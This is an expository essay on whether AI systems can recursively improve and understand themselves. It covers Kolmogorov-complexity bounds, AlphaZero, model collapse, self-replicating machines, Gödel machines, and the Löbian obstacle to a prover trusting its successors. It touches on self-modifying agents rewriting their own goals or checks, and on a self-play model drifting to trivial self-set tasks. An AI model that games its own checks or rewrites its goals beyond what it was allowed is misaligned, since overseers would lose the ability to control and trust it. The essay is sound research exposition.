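In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman raises a modern version of the objection. Engineers train a network by lowering its loss function, which measures how badly it performs. They use the gradient to find the small change to the weights that would lower the loss fastest. Klainerman asks what the loss function would be for discovering calculus or evolution, and "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?" He accepts that training can produce unexpected abilities, but only within a space of possibilities that people have defined. In his view, anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion should explain how training could produce new conceptual frameworks.

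The history of his example partly supports him. Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 seconds of arc per century. In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with the square of the distance. The astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out in 1894 that changing the exponent from 2 to about 2.00000016 would remove the error. A program that improved Newton's theory by small adjustments might well have stopped at Hall's formula, although the Moon's motion later ruled it out. Einstein's 1915 theory predicts Mercury's orbit correctly with no extra number to adjust, but it describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, so nobody could have reached it by adjusting Newton's exponent.

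However, training a network that proposes theories differs from tuning a theory. The gradient changes the network's weights, and the network can then write a theory that looks nothing like its last one. Its makers need only a way to score its theories. For theories of gravity, they could score how well each one predicts observations and how few adjustable numbers it needs.

Scoring is harder in pure mathematics. In 1824, Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve every equation of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, by relating the question to the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Klainerman writes that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Rewarding a system only for correct proofs would not favor work like Galois's over work like Abel's. Its makers could reward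 concepts that shorten later proofs, but mathematicians took decades to find out how useful Galois's concepts were.

Klainerman was disputing a prediction by Jacob Tsimerman, who in July 2026 won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Tsimerman says in Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) that within two years AI will be better than mathematicians at mathematics. In his prize lecture, he said he expected AI to propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs (Freiberger and Thomas, *ICM 2026*, 2026). Klainerman calls such confident predictions irresponsible, partly because they demoralise young mathematicians.

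Events have favoured Tsimerman on proofs. In October 2026 Klainerman thought AI was still far from taking over all theorem proving, and the next month it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. But Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859, so the proof is weaker evidence that AI can decide which questions to ask and which concepts to define, and the self-understanding claim depends on those abilities. The theory of why neural networks generalise has not been stated as a conjecture, so a learner would have to find the right concepts before it had anything to prove.

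### How much a program can add to itself

The objection about information uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Suppose a program p reads an input x and prints an output y. Anyone can build another program that prints y by joining together:

- the text of p
- the shortest program that prints x
- a short set of instructions for printing x and feeding it to p

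The shortest program for y cannot be longer than this one, so

K(y) ≤ length(p) + K(x) + c

where c is the length of the instructions, which are the same for every p and x. If a learner receives no input, K(x) adds nothing. A seed of a million bits that never looks at the world cannot print a successor whose complexity is much more than a million bits, even if the successor fills a warehouse with disks.

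In a mailing-list message titled *Is there a model for RSI?*, data compression specialist Matt Mahoney (2008) lists arguments against recursive self-improvement (RSI), including that a machine cannot output a machine of greater complexity. Peter de Blanc found an exception, which McCabe (2008) quotes in a message with the same title. In his example, a machine builds a copy of itself with a model number one higher than its own, and each copy does the same. The series never ends, but there are only finitely many programs of any given length, so some copy must eventually be more complex than the original.

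The increase is tiny. To rebuild copy number n, you need the first machine and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write, or about 20 bits for the millionth copy and 40 for the trillionth.

Mahoney's 2010 result extends this to any program that improves itself without outside help. Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, summarises it. Mahoney defines a goal as a rule that gives every output a score. P₁ is the starting program, each program prints the next one, and each must do better at the goal than the one before. Nothing enters from outside, so P₁ and the generation number n determine Pₙ completely:

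K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(n) + c

K(n) grows roughly as log₂ n. Since every generation takes some time, K(n) also grows at most logarithmically with time. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

Mahoney meant "without outside help" strictly. *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes a message in which he says that recursive self-improvement uses no external information beyond what was available at the start. He excludes machine learning, human education and evolution. His result therefore does not apply to most of the ways people and machines have become more capable so far.

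### Why the bound does not limit ability

Even in a closed system, complexity is different from ability. A record of a million coin flips has very high complexity but no ability. McCabe adds that a billion computers are hardly more complex than one, though they can do far more work. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a program that prints out the whole universe, including every possible outcome of chance events. The program would need only the laws of physics, which he guesses might take 500 bits, so by this measure everything that every civilisation ever learned would come to 500 bits.

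A short program can also eventually find a proof of every theorem that follows from a fixed set of axioms. It lists all strings of symbols in order of length, checks whether each is a valid proof, and prints those that are. Klainerman notes that this kind of search is usually hopelessly slow. With 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of a thousand characters, and many proofs are longer than that. A mathematician who finds one of these proofs in a week is much more capable than the program, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't reflect this difference because it ignores running time.

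AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, showed how much a learner can gain from computation. Its makers gave it the rules of chess, shogi and Go but no human games. It began with a network whose weights were random and repeated the following cycle:

1. AlphaZero plays a game against itself. Before each move it uses the network to look ahead along promising lines, which usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
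2. Training then changes the network so that its first guesses are closer to the moves the search preferred, and its forecasts of the winner are closer to the actual result.
3. The better network makes the next search better too.

AlphaZero became far stronger than any human player. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the game's rules and the training algorithm are both short, so classical measures of information imply that the network learned next to nothing. A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity*, a LessWrong post, compares AlphaZero after one game of self-play with AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games. The two have almost the same complexity, because the programs that produce them differ only in the number of games, but only the second can play Go well without further training.

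Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes limited computing time into account. For some data X, consider only the programs P that run within a given time limit, and choose the one that minimises

length(P) + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here P(X) is the probability that the program assigns to the data, and E means the average. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with this time limit can find. The other term measures what still looks random to that learner.

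Coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because no program can predict them. A long row of zeros also has almost none, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, has more because shapes emerge that move and collide in regular ways. An observer with unlimited time could run the rules, but one with limited time does better to learn how the shapes behave, and a description of their behavior can be much longer than the rules. So computation can create structure for real learners to discover, since their time is limited.

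Yampolskiy also gives a short proof that no program can make itself able to solve a problem that it could not solve before. Any change the program makes to itself is part of what it can do, so if the changed version solves the problem, the original could already solve it. This argument holds only if "can solve" includes building something else that solves the problem. Yudkowsky compares such reasoning to concluding that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist because she produced Einstein.

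Some limits remain. No closed program can decide, for all programs much longer than itself, whether they will ever stop. The AI researcher Shane Legg also proved that a program able to learn every sequence up to a high complexity must be highly complex itself. But people cannot do these things either, so these limits are no reason to think a machine would fail to find a theory that people could find.

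### Training on one's own output

AlphaZero had rules that decided who won. A language model that writes its own training data may have nothing of the kind. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show why this matters. A language model gives a probability to every possible text. Call these probabilities Q, and suppose that a successor with probabilities R learns only to predict what the model writes. The successor's average error is

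H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how unpredictable the model's writing is, which the successor cannot change. D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. In practice the successor will differ a little by accident, but nothing makes those differences tend towards improvement.

The accidents also tend to reduce variety. Zenil and colleagues consider a simple model in which each generation copies the output frequencies found in N samples from the previous generation. Diversity, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, falls on average by a fraction 1/N each generation. With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the diversity is left after 100 generations and almost none after 1,000.

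Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse, and it attracted a lot of attention in 2024. Models trained on the output of earlier models lost rare cases and exaggerated errors, which seemed to be a problem for any system that makes its own training data. Later work suggested that collapse is much easier to avoid than it first appeared. Zenil and colleagues review the results and find that replacing real data with synthetic data can cause collapse, while keeping the real data and adding synthetic data to it can prevent it.

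They also work out how much real data is enough in a simple model. If a fraction α of each generation's training data comes from the real distribution and the rest from the latest model, each generation multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α.

- If α shrinks as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after t generations is 1/(t + 1) of what it was, so it eventually disappears. The share of real text shrinks like this if each generation adds an equal batch of synthetic text to the pile and nobody throws anything away.
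- If α shrinks as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error remains for ever.

If α stays below 1, the error disappears exactly when the fractions α add up to infinity. When each generation sees only N samples, the error still disappears if N × α also grows without limit, because the correction then outweighs the sampling noise. But a model that meets both conditions only comes to match the real data. To surpass the data, it needs some way to tell better answers from worse ones.

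Zenil and colleagues do not require the outside signal to come from people. The rules of a game, a proof checker, the measured speed of a program and the result of an experiment all count. They think open-ended improvement also requires "symbolic model synthesis", their term for building explicit programs, equations or causal models and testing their consequences. A neural network that does this qualifies. They accept that leading AI systems already use such methods, but still consider those systems limited. Their case against unlimited self-improvement is therefore strong for a model that only imitates its own text, but much weaker for the systems AI companies now build.

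A language model can also set itself tasks, attempt them and mark its own answers. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that such systems often improve for a few rounds and then stall or get worse. In one case, the model increasingly set itself trivial problems, such as a function that returns its input unchanged. Some systems benefit when researchers regularly supply real answers to correct the marking. Liu and colleagues conclude that lasting improvement needs three things: marking and task-setting that keep pace with the model's growing skill, a model that gets larger or thinks for longer, and new information from outside.

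### What has to come from outside

If you flip a coin and hide the result, neither a learner nor any successor it designs can deduce how the coin landed. Facts like this have to come from observation. More generally, the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, shows that no calculation on a set of data can yield more information about the world than the data and the learner's background knowledge already contain.

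But a learner may be far from having used all the information it has. Zenil and colleagues give an example that amounts to looking for a prize in one of n boxes. With 1,024 boxes, knowing where the prize is takes 10 bits. A learner that has opened half of them has 5.5 bits on average, and it can get the rest by opening more of the boxes it already has.

A learner studying its own design would be in a similar position. Its training code, data and weights are files it could read. If it retrains a small network with one change to the learning rule, it is running an experiment, but also doing a calculation whose result the files already determine. It may therefore be able to explain much of its own design without new observations. It would still need new data to find out how well a design works in situations unlike those in its files, and measurements to find out how a new kind of chip behaves.

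Observation also supplies questions. Klainerman cites the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought physics had given mathematicians problems they would never have thought of on their own. Computer experiments can do this too. Using only a computer and some photographs, researchers trained networks on shuffled labels and found a puzzle about generalisation that existing theory had not led them to expect.

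The learner also needs to find out whether its ideas are good. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% relied on a target that a machine could check, such as a test suite or an answer key. It found hardly any working self-improvement loops in fields such as law and history, where experts have to judge the results. The design of learners falls in between. A machine can measure whether a new network scores better than the old one, which is enough to support a claim of improvement, but it is much harder to automate judging whether a theory explains the score.

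Finally, computation has to come from outside. A closed, deterministic machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so it must eventually repeat itself. For any realistic m, the machine would wear out long before then, and the practical limit is speed. Training a very large network may be the only sure way to test its design, so a learner with all the right ideas could still spend most of its time waiting for results.

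## How a machine can describe itself and rewrite itself by proof

A learner that studies its own design needs a description of that design. A machine can contain a complete description of itself, although this seems to lead to an infinite regress. The description is part of the machine, so it seems that it would have to include a description of itself, which would include a description of that description, and so on.

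The mathematician John von Neumann raised a related difficulty in a 1948 lecture, *The general and logical theory of automata*. If machine A can build machine B, A seems to need a complete description of B and the equipment to read and follow it. A should therefore be more complicated than B, and each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. But living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods their descendants have become more complicated.

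### One tape, two uses

Von Neumann's answer was a design for a machine that copies itself. It floats in a reservoir with a large supply of loose parts, of about a dozen simple kinds, and consists of three units and a tape:

- The constructor can read a tape that describes any machine, and build that machine from the loose parts.
- The copier can duplicate any tape, whatever is on it.
- The controller makes the constructor build what the tape describes, makes the copier duplicate the tape, puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it.

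The tape describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not itself. The machine follows the tape as instructions for building these three units and also copies it as data, without interpreting it. The new machine therefore gets a complete tape even though no tape describes a tape, which avoids an endless series of descriptions within descriptions. The design isn't circular either, because an engineer can design the three units to work with any tape and then write the tape that describes them.

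Biologists later found that cells treat DNA in much the same way, reading it to make proteins and separately copying it for their offspring. Von Neumann also worked on a version of his machine on a grid of cells that change state by fixed rules. Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first complete implementation in 1995, using slightly different rules. Their machine has a body of 6,329 cells and a tape of 145,315, and takes about 63 billion steps to copy itself.

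### Programs that contain their own text

The same trick works in software. This line of Python prints itself exactly:

`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The first half stores some text under the name s. The second half prints that text, replacing %r with a quoted copy of it. The doubled percent sign prints as a single one. The program uses the stored text twice, as a template and as the text inserted into it.

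A program can do much more with its own text than print it. Write run(p, x) for the result of running program p on input x. Kleene's recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, states that for any computable rule f that turns every program into a program, there is a program e such that

run(e, x) = run(f(e), x) for every input x

If f turns each program into one that prints it, then e prints itself. If f turns each program into one that searches it for bugs, then e searches itself for bugs. A programmer can therefore write a program as if it had access to its own full text, and the theorem guarantees that a working version exists.

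A running machine still cannot keep an up-to-date record of everything in its memory, because the record would need as much room as the memory itself. But it can keep a description of how it started and work out from that whatever it needs to know about its later states.

These results remove an objection to the self-understanding claim, but they do little to support it. The line of Python contains every character of its own source code but no explanation of why the code works. The same would be true of a neural network that had its own training code, data and weights.

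### A threshold for building something better

Von Neumann thought that his design also showed how machines could become more complicated over the generations. Suppose the tape describes the three units and an extra unit, F, which does some other job. The offspring will have F even if the parent did not. If a random change alters the description of F, the offspring will have a slightly different unit, F′, and will pass it on. A random change to the description of the constructor, the copier or the controller will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce.

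This is consistent with the bound on how much complexity a closed program can add to itself, because the parent's tape already contained the information needed to build F, and the random accidents add information from outside.

Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical level of complication can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build equals or superiors, in a process that could become "explosive". He guessed that the critical number of parts was in the millions, but said it would depend on the choice of parts and that nobody had yet properly defined complication. Later designers have made self-copying patterns with fewer than 13,000 grid cells, including the tape, but these cells are not comparable to his mechanical parts.

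Self-copying alone does not put a machine above the threshold. The computer scientist Christopher Langton designed loops, much smaller than von Neumann's machine, that copy themselves on a grid, but they cannot build anything else and so have little scope to evolve. Von Neumann's machine has more scope because its constructor can build whatever a tape describes. Crossing the threshold only makes better offspring possible, and something else, such as natural selection, has to favour them over the far more numerous bad ones.

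### A similar threshold for language models?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose that self-improving AI has a threshold of the same kind. They use "introspection" to mean a system's ability to simulate its own operation and to choose changes to itself accordingly. Their formal example is a program that does three things in turn:

1. It simulates its own source code for a limited number of steps.
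2. It gives the simulated run a score.
3. It uses the score to produce a modified version of its code, which then runs in its place.

Kleene's theorem guarantees that such a program exists if the scoring and modifying procedures always finish. The number of steps is limited because a program that simulated itself without a limit might never finish.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if it starts with this kind of architecture. They suggest that AI systems below the threshold will level off or get worse as errors accumulate. They also prove, within their model, that if a self-contained program can deliberately change every part of itself, it must contain a description of its whole body and the means to read that description, much as von Neumann's machine does.

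The evidence on language models comes from a review of earlier experiments, and it is mixed. Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, which suggests that the first had some information about itself that the second lacked. Song and colleagues tested 21 models on questions of grammar and found no such advantage. Other researchers trained models to have particular tendencies, such as taking risks, and found that the models could then describe those tendencies accurately. However, models that revise their own answers often stop improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback they sometimes make correct answers worse. Zhang and colleagues call this combination "quasi-introspection".

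They are careful not to overstate their results. They ran no new experiments, cannot measure how far a model is from the threshold, and say that Kleene's theorem does not show that current models are below it. Their theorems also do not show that a system above the threshold would improve. They prove that their program could eventually turn itself into any program, but nearly all programs are useless.

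The weakest part of the case is the step from self-contained programs to language models. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model's weights are far too large to fit in its context window, the text it can take in at one time. But a model working as a software agent could write a program that examines or changes the weights in a file, without loading them all into its context window. It could also edit and rerun its training code. A system like this is not self-contained, so the theorem about self-contained programs does not limit it.

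The models may also stall for the simpler reason that they have no reliable way to check whether a revision is better. AlphaZero contained no description of itself, but it had a reliable checker and improved enormously. Zhang and colleagues could reply that AlphaZero got better at playing, not at designing learners. That distinction is fair, but to support the conjecture they would need examples of systems that had a reliable checker and still stalled because they lacked self-knowledge.

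### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that starts with a complete description of itself and uses that description to look for improvements. The program may rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to their own provability.

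The machine's aim is to get as much reward as it can before the end of its life at time T. Its utility at time t is the expected total

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

where r is the reward at each step. The makers can choose a different utility, as long as they can write it as a formula. They install an initial solver, which can be any program for acting in the world (critics have complained that nobody says how to design a good one). They also install a set of axioms:

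- Hardware axioms state how each instruction changes the machine's memory. One might state that the counter holding the address of the current instruction goes up by one unless the instruction is a jump.
- Software axioms state what is in the memory at the start, including the solver, the program that searches for proofs and the axioms themselves.
- Environment axioms state whatever the makers know or assume about the world, such as that it follows some unknown computable probability distribution.
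- Utility axioms define the goal, and state which inputs count as rewards and how much each action costs.

The machine also has the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability. Schmidhuber notes that the software axioms can include the whole initial program, because software can contain a program that prints the software.

While the solver interacts with the world, the proof searcher tries out small programs that write proofs. These programs can add a line to a proof only by calling a few fixed instructions, such as "add axiom number n" or "apply this rule to these two lines", so they cannot write an invalid proof. They can also read part of the machine's memory and use the contents as a theorem. This lets a sensor reading enter a proof, but the machine has to avoid memory that changes while a program is reading it.

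A proof-writing program can also propose a rewrite, which is another program that will alter the machine's code. The searcher is looking for a proof of the target theorem for that rewrite:

u(run the rewrite at time t) > u(keep searching at time t)

When the machine finds such a proof and there is still time before t, it runs the rewrite. The rewrite may replace the solver, the proof searcher, the axioms or even the utility formula. But the machine will change its goal only if it can prove that the change is better by its current goal, so it cannot simply rewrite the utility formula to give itself a higher score.

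### Why the rewrites are optimal

A program that accepts the first improvement it finds might miss a larger one. A Gödel machine avoids this, according to Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem. If its axioms are consistent, every rewrite it carries out has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one.

The proof is short because the target theorem already compares making the present rewrite with continuing to search, and the value of continuing includes any better rewrites the machine would find later. Suppose that running the present rewrite is worth 10 units of reward, but continuing the search is worth 15 because the machine would soon find a much better rewrite. Then the target theorem for the present rewrite is false, so the machine will not be able to prove it and will carry on searching.

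The same reasoning covers later generations. If the rewrite would damage the machine's ability to make good changes in future, that loss lowers the rewrite's utility now. The machine therefore doesn't need one program to improve its solver, a second to improve the first, and so on.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, for two reasons. First, Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also have to be true. If an environment axiom wrongly states that a bridge will hold, the machine could validly prove that it should drive across. Second, "optimal" means better than continuing with the machine's current searcher. If that searcher is so slow that it would find nothing else in the machine's lifetime, even a tiny improvement counts as globally optimal.

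The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will find any improvements. Some improvements may not be provable from the machine's axioms, and the machine must ignore them. Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry us, because people could not prove them either. But people often adopt improvements based on experiments, without a proof.

### What the machine starts with and what it discovers

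The makers of a Gödel machine give it an exact description of its own design, including how its hardware works, what its software is, what its goal is and what they know about its surroundings. Schmidhuber also worked out why the design should succeed before anyone could build it. The machine itself discovers improvements, along with the theorems about its own behaviour that it needs to justify them.

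The Gödel machine is therefore a clear theoretical model for the improvement claim, since it starts from a working system and finds a better one. It is a much weaker model for the self-understanding claim. Its proofs could explain some facts about its own performance that its makers did not know, but nobody designed it to look for a general theory of why learners work, and it would do so only if that helped it prove a target theorem. It does not support the origin claim at all, because people have to supply the entire first machine.

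### The cost of searching for proofs

Schmidhuber shows that the initial proof searcher is, in one sense, as fast as possible. It divides its time among proof-writing programs according to their probabilities, which are high for short programs and low for long ones. In phase i of the search, a program with probability P may run for up to 2ⁱ × P steps. A program with a probability of 1/1,024 first runs in phase 10, for one step. It gets up to 1,024 steps in phase 20 and about a million in phase 30.

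If a program with probability P can write the required proof in N steps, the whole search takes at most N/P steps, up to a small factor. Computer scientists often describe running times in O notation, which ignores constant factors. P does not depend on how hard the theorem is, so N/P and N are equivalent in this notation.

In practice, 1/P can be enormous because it doubles with every extra bit in the program, as does the number of candidates in a blind search for a theory. Schmidhuber puts the slowdown in earlier methods of this kind at far more than a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A program of only about 3,300 bits, or roughly 400 characters of text, is enough to reach that factor.

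Unlike those earlier methods, a Gödel machine can in principle remove the slowdown by rewriting its proof searcher. But it has to find the first such rewrite with the slow searcher. Its makers can help by supplying useful theorems at the start, and Schmidhuber ends by asking which theorems those should be.

No complete Gödel machine is known to exist. Recent systems with similar names, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, judge changes by tests instead of proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, also use coding tests to approximate the ideal machine. They found that a program's test score can be a poor guide to the quality of its own later modifications, which the target theorem would have taken into account.

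### Löb's theorem

Faster computers and better proof search would not remove another obstacle, which comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let φ be any statement. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

Löb's theorem shows that a set of axioms T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only for statements φ that it already proves, even though asserting this for every φ only means that T does not prove falsehoods. For example, if T proved "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. So no consistent T of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

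The proof uses self-reference. Assume that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".

1. Construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then φ". This is possible by much the same trick as in the self-printing program.
2. Suppose that T proves S. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that T can describe, so T also proves "T proves S". Putting this together with S gives φ, so T proves φ.
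3. T can itself follow the reasoning in step 2, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves φ".
4. By assumption, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". With step 3, this means that T proves "if T proves S, then φ".
5. But that is just S. So T proves S, and by step 2 it proves φ.

### Why a prover cannot trust its successor

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows what this means for a machine that needs a proof before it departs from a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but not fully trusted component may suggest another action, but it must attach a proof from the axioms T that the action is at least as good as the default. A simple verifier checks the proof, and the machine takes the default action if the proof has any error.

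We can see from outside that this is a sensible design, provided that we believe what T proves. Now suppose the suggested action is to build a successor with the same design and the same axioms, but with a better component for making suggestions. To approve it, the machine has to prove that the successor's actions will be good ones:

1. By reading the successor's code, the machine can prove that the successor will take a non-default action only if T proves the action to be at least as good as the default.
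2. The machine needs to conclude that the action really will be at least as good.
3. To get from one to the other, it needs "if T proves that this action is at least as good as the default, then it is", for every action that the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about an action only if T already proves that the action is at least as good as the default.

So T would have to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, including the reckless ones. That claim is usually false, so the machine cannot approve the successor, even though the successor works the same way the machine does. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

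The machine could get round this if it worked out everything the successor would do and checked each action separately. But the point of building a cleverer successor is that it will find actions that its maker would not have found. Fallenstein and Soares call the general problem Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, in the paper announced by MIRI's *New report* (2015). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

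Gödel machines face the obstacle too, according to Fallenstein and Soares. A Gödel machine has to compare a rewrite with keeping its present code, which will go on acting on proofs. It cannot prove that its axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, its present code could prove anything, and might by luck approve the best possible action. The machine therefore cannot prove that the rewrite is strictly better than keeping its present code.

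This does not refute the global optimality theorem, which would hold even for a machine that never rewrote itself. Nor does it rule out every rewrite. Schmidhuber describes a world in which a machine gets the greatest possible reward by pressing a lever repeatedly. A rewrite that starts pressing immediately is provably better than one that starts later, whatever might be proved in the future. The obstacle matters most when the successor will keep reasoning for itself, as recursive self-improvement requires.

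The problem extends beyond theorem provers. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and philosophers use to model rational agents, become inconsistent if the agents can reason about self-referential sentences. It presents two logics that avoid the inconsistency.

### The danger of assuming trust

Adding an axiom that whatever the successor proves is true makes the system inconsistent, by Löb's theorem, if the successor uses the same axioms, including the new one. Fallenstein and Soares give an example that shows the problem without formal logic.

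A machine has the goal that someone or something presses a button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves it in exactly the same position at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a sound argument that the button will still get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it waits. The same argument applies at every step, so the machine never presses the button.

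Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox. A machine whose axioms do not let it trust its future self cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button. Being unable to trust a successor is therefore sometimes useful, and any remedy has to allow good rewrites without also letting the machine justify endless delay.

### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed, is to give each successor slightly weaker axioms. Let T₀ be the standard axioms of mathematics. T₁ adds to T₀ the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds to T₁ the same principle about T₁, and so on. A machine that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes the principle that whatever T₆ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the machine reaches T₀, where this method stops. Its makers could start it at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀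 and it would probably never run out of theories, but it would be odd if a machine had to give up some of its mathematics every time it improved.

Benja Fallenstein found a sequence of true theories in which this never happens. Each theory proves that the next is right about statements of a certain form, so the machine can keep moving to the next theory forever. An example is "at every time t, the machine has not yet opened the valve", which a computer could check separately for each time; only statements of this kind are covered. "The machine will press the button at some time" does not have this form, so the remedy does not directly bring back the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares show that a machine could use the remedy to compare expected rewards, provided that later rewards count for less and everything in the comparison is computable. They still regarded the general problem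 as unsolved.

Other researchers have tried replacing proof with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues developed a system that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities. It avoided the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein showed that the procrastination paradox still arises in almost the same form. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers programs that estimate quantities from arguments weaker than proofs. Such a program might raise its estimate after learning that a good argument for a higher one exists, even without having the argument. This would be a kind of self-trust, and Löb's theorem does not seem to rule it out. But nobody knew how to build such a program well enough to test the idea.

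"Tiling" is a machine's ability to approve successors of its own kind, generation after generation, and is named after the repeating pattern of tiles on a floor. The recent paper *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* models a machine that is slightly mistaken about what its successor will choose. In this model, the mistake carries over into the final result at the same size. This is encouraging, but it does not guarantee that tiling will work, because the mistake has to shrink towards zero as the machine learns.

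Limiting what the machine may change can also avoid the problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting a successor only prove theorems while the original machine takes all the actions, or making some parts of the code off limits. A reader commenting on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about tiling research, asks whether a fixed top level would make it easier to show that a very powerful system has desirable properties. If people keep control of the checker and no successor can alter it, people have to decide whether the checker is trustworthy, so the machine does not have to prove it. However, the checker then improves only if people improve it.

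This approach looks more practical than it did in 2003, because language models can now write long proofs that a computer can check. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes letting a program modify itself freely as long as every modification comes with a proof. This would make it possible to prove facts about the whole system even though its code keeps changing. For example, the program could have to prove before each change that it will still never delete its backup files. The program doesn't have to prove that its axioms are sound, but somebody has to state exactly what the proof should guarantee.

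## What proof cannot establish about a powerful learner

Amin proposes that every change to a program must come with a proof. An ambitious maker might then ask for a proof that the successor is a powerful general learner. Shane Legg (2006) showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no such proof exists above a certain level of power.

Legg started from an ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that Solomonoff essentially solved the problem of learning from experience. But no computer can carry out his method exactly. Legg asked whether a predictor that a computer can run could be as simple and general as Solomonoff's.

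### Learning a sequence

Legg reduces learning to guessing the next digit of a sequence. He defines a sequence as an endless string of 0s and 1s that some program can print, and its complexity as the length of the shortest such program. A predictor is a program that reads the digits so far and always finishes with a guess at the next one. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, so that from some point on every guess is right. Nobody has to know when it has reached that point. Legg also gives predictors unlimited time, memory and data, so a shortage of these cannot explain any failure.

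A very simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, even if a million coin flips come first. This might suggest that a short, clever program could learn everything. But for any predictor p, there is a sequence on which it is always wrong:

1. Run p before it has seen any digits, and write down the opposite of its guess.
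2. Show p that digit, and write down the opposite of its next guess.
3. Carry on in the same way for ever.

A program that prints this sequence needs only a copy of p and a short instruction to reverse its guesses. So

K(sequence) ≤ K(p) + c

where c is the same for every p. Making p guess at random does not help much. The program can estimate which digit p is less likely to choose, and p then does no better than someone tossing a coin.

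### Powerful predictors are complex

Say that a predictor has power n if it can learn every sequence of complexity n or less. Suppose that p has power n. The sequence that defeats p must have a complexity greater than n, because p can learn all the others. But the complexity of that sequence is at most K(p) + c. Therefore

K(p) > n − c

A predictor with a power of one million must contain about a million bits. The earlier bound on how much complexity a program can add to itself applied only to programs that receive no outside input. This bound holds even though the predictor can read any amount of the sequence, so it needs some information that the sequence does not supply.

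Predictors of every power do exist, and they need not be much longer than the bound requires. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that go on printing digits for ever. Legg builds a predictor with the number h written into it. After seeing k digits, it does the following:

1. It runs all the programs of at most n bits side by side, until h of them have printed k + 1 digits.
2. Among those h programs, it looks for one whose first k digits match the sequence so far.
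3. It guesses the next digit that this program printed.

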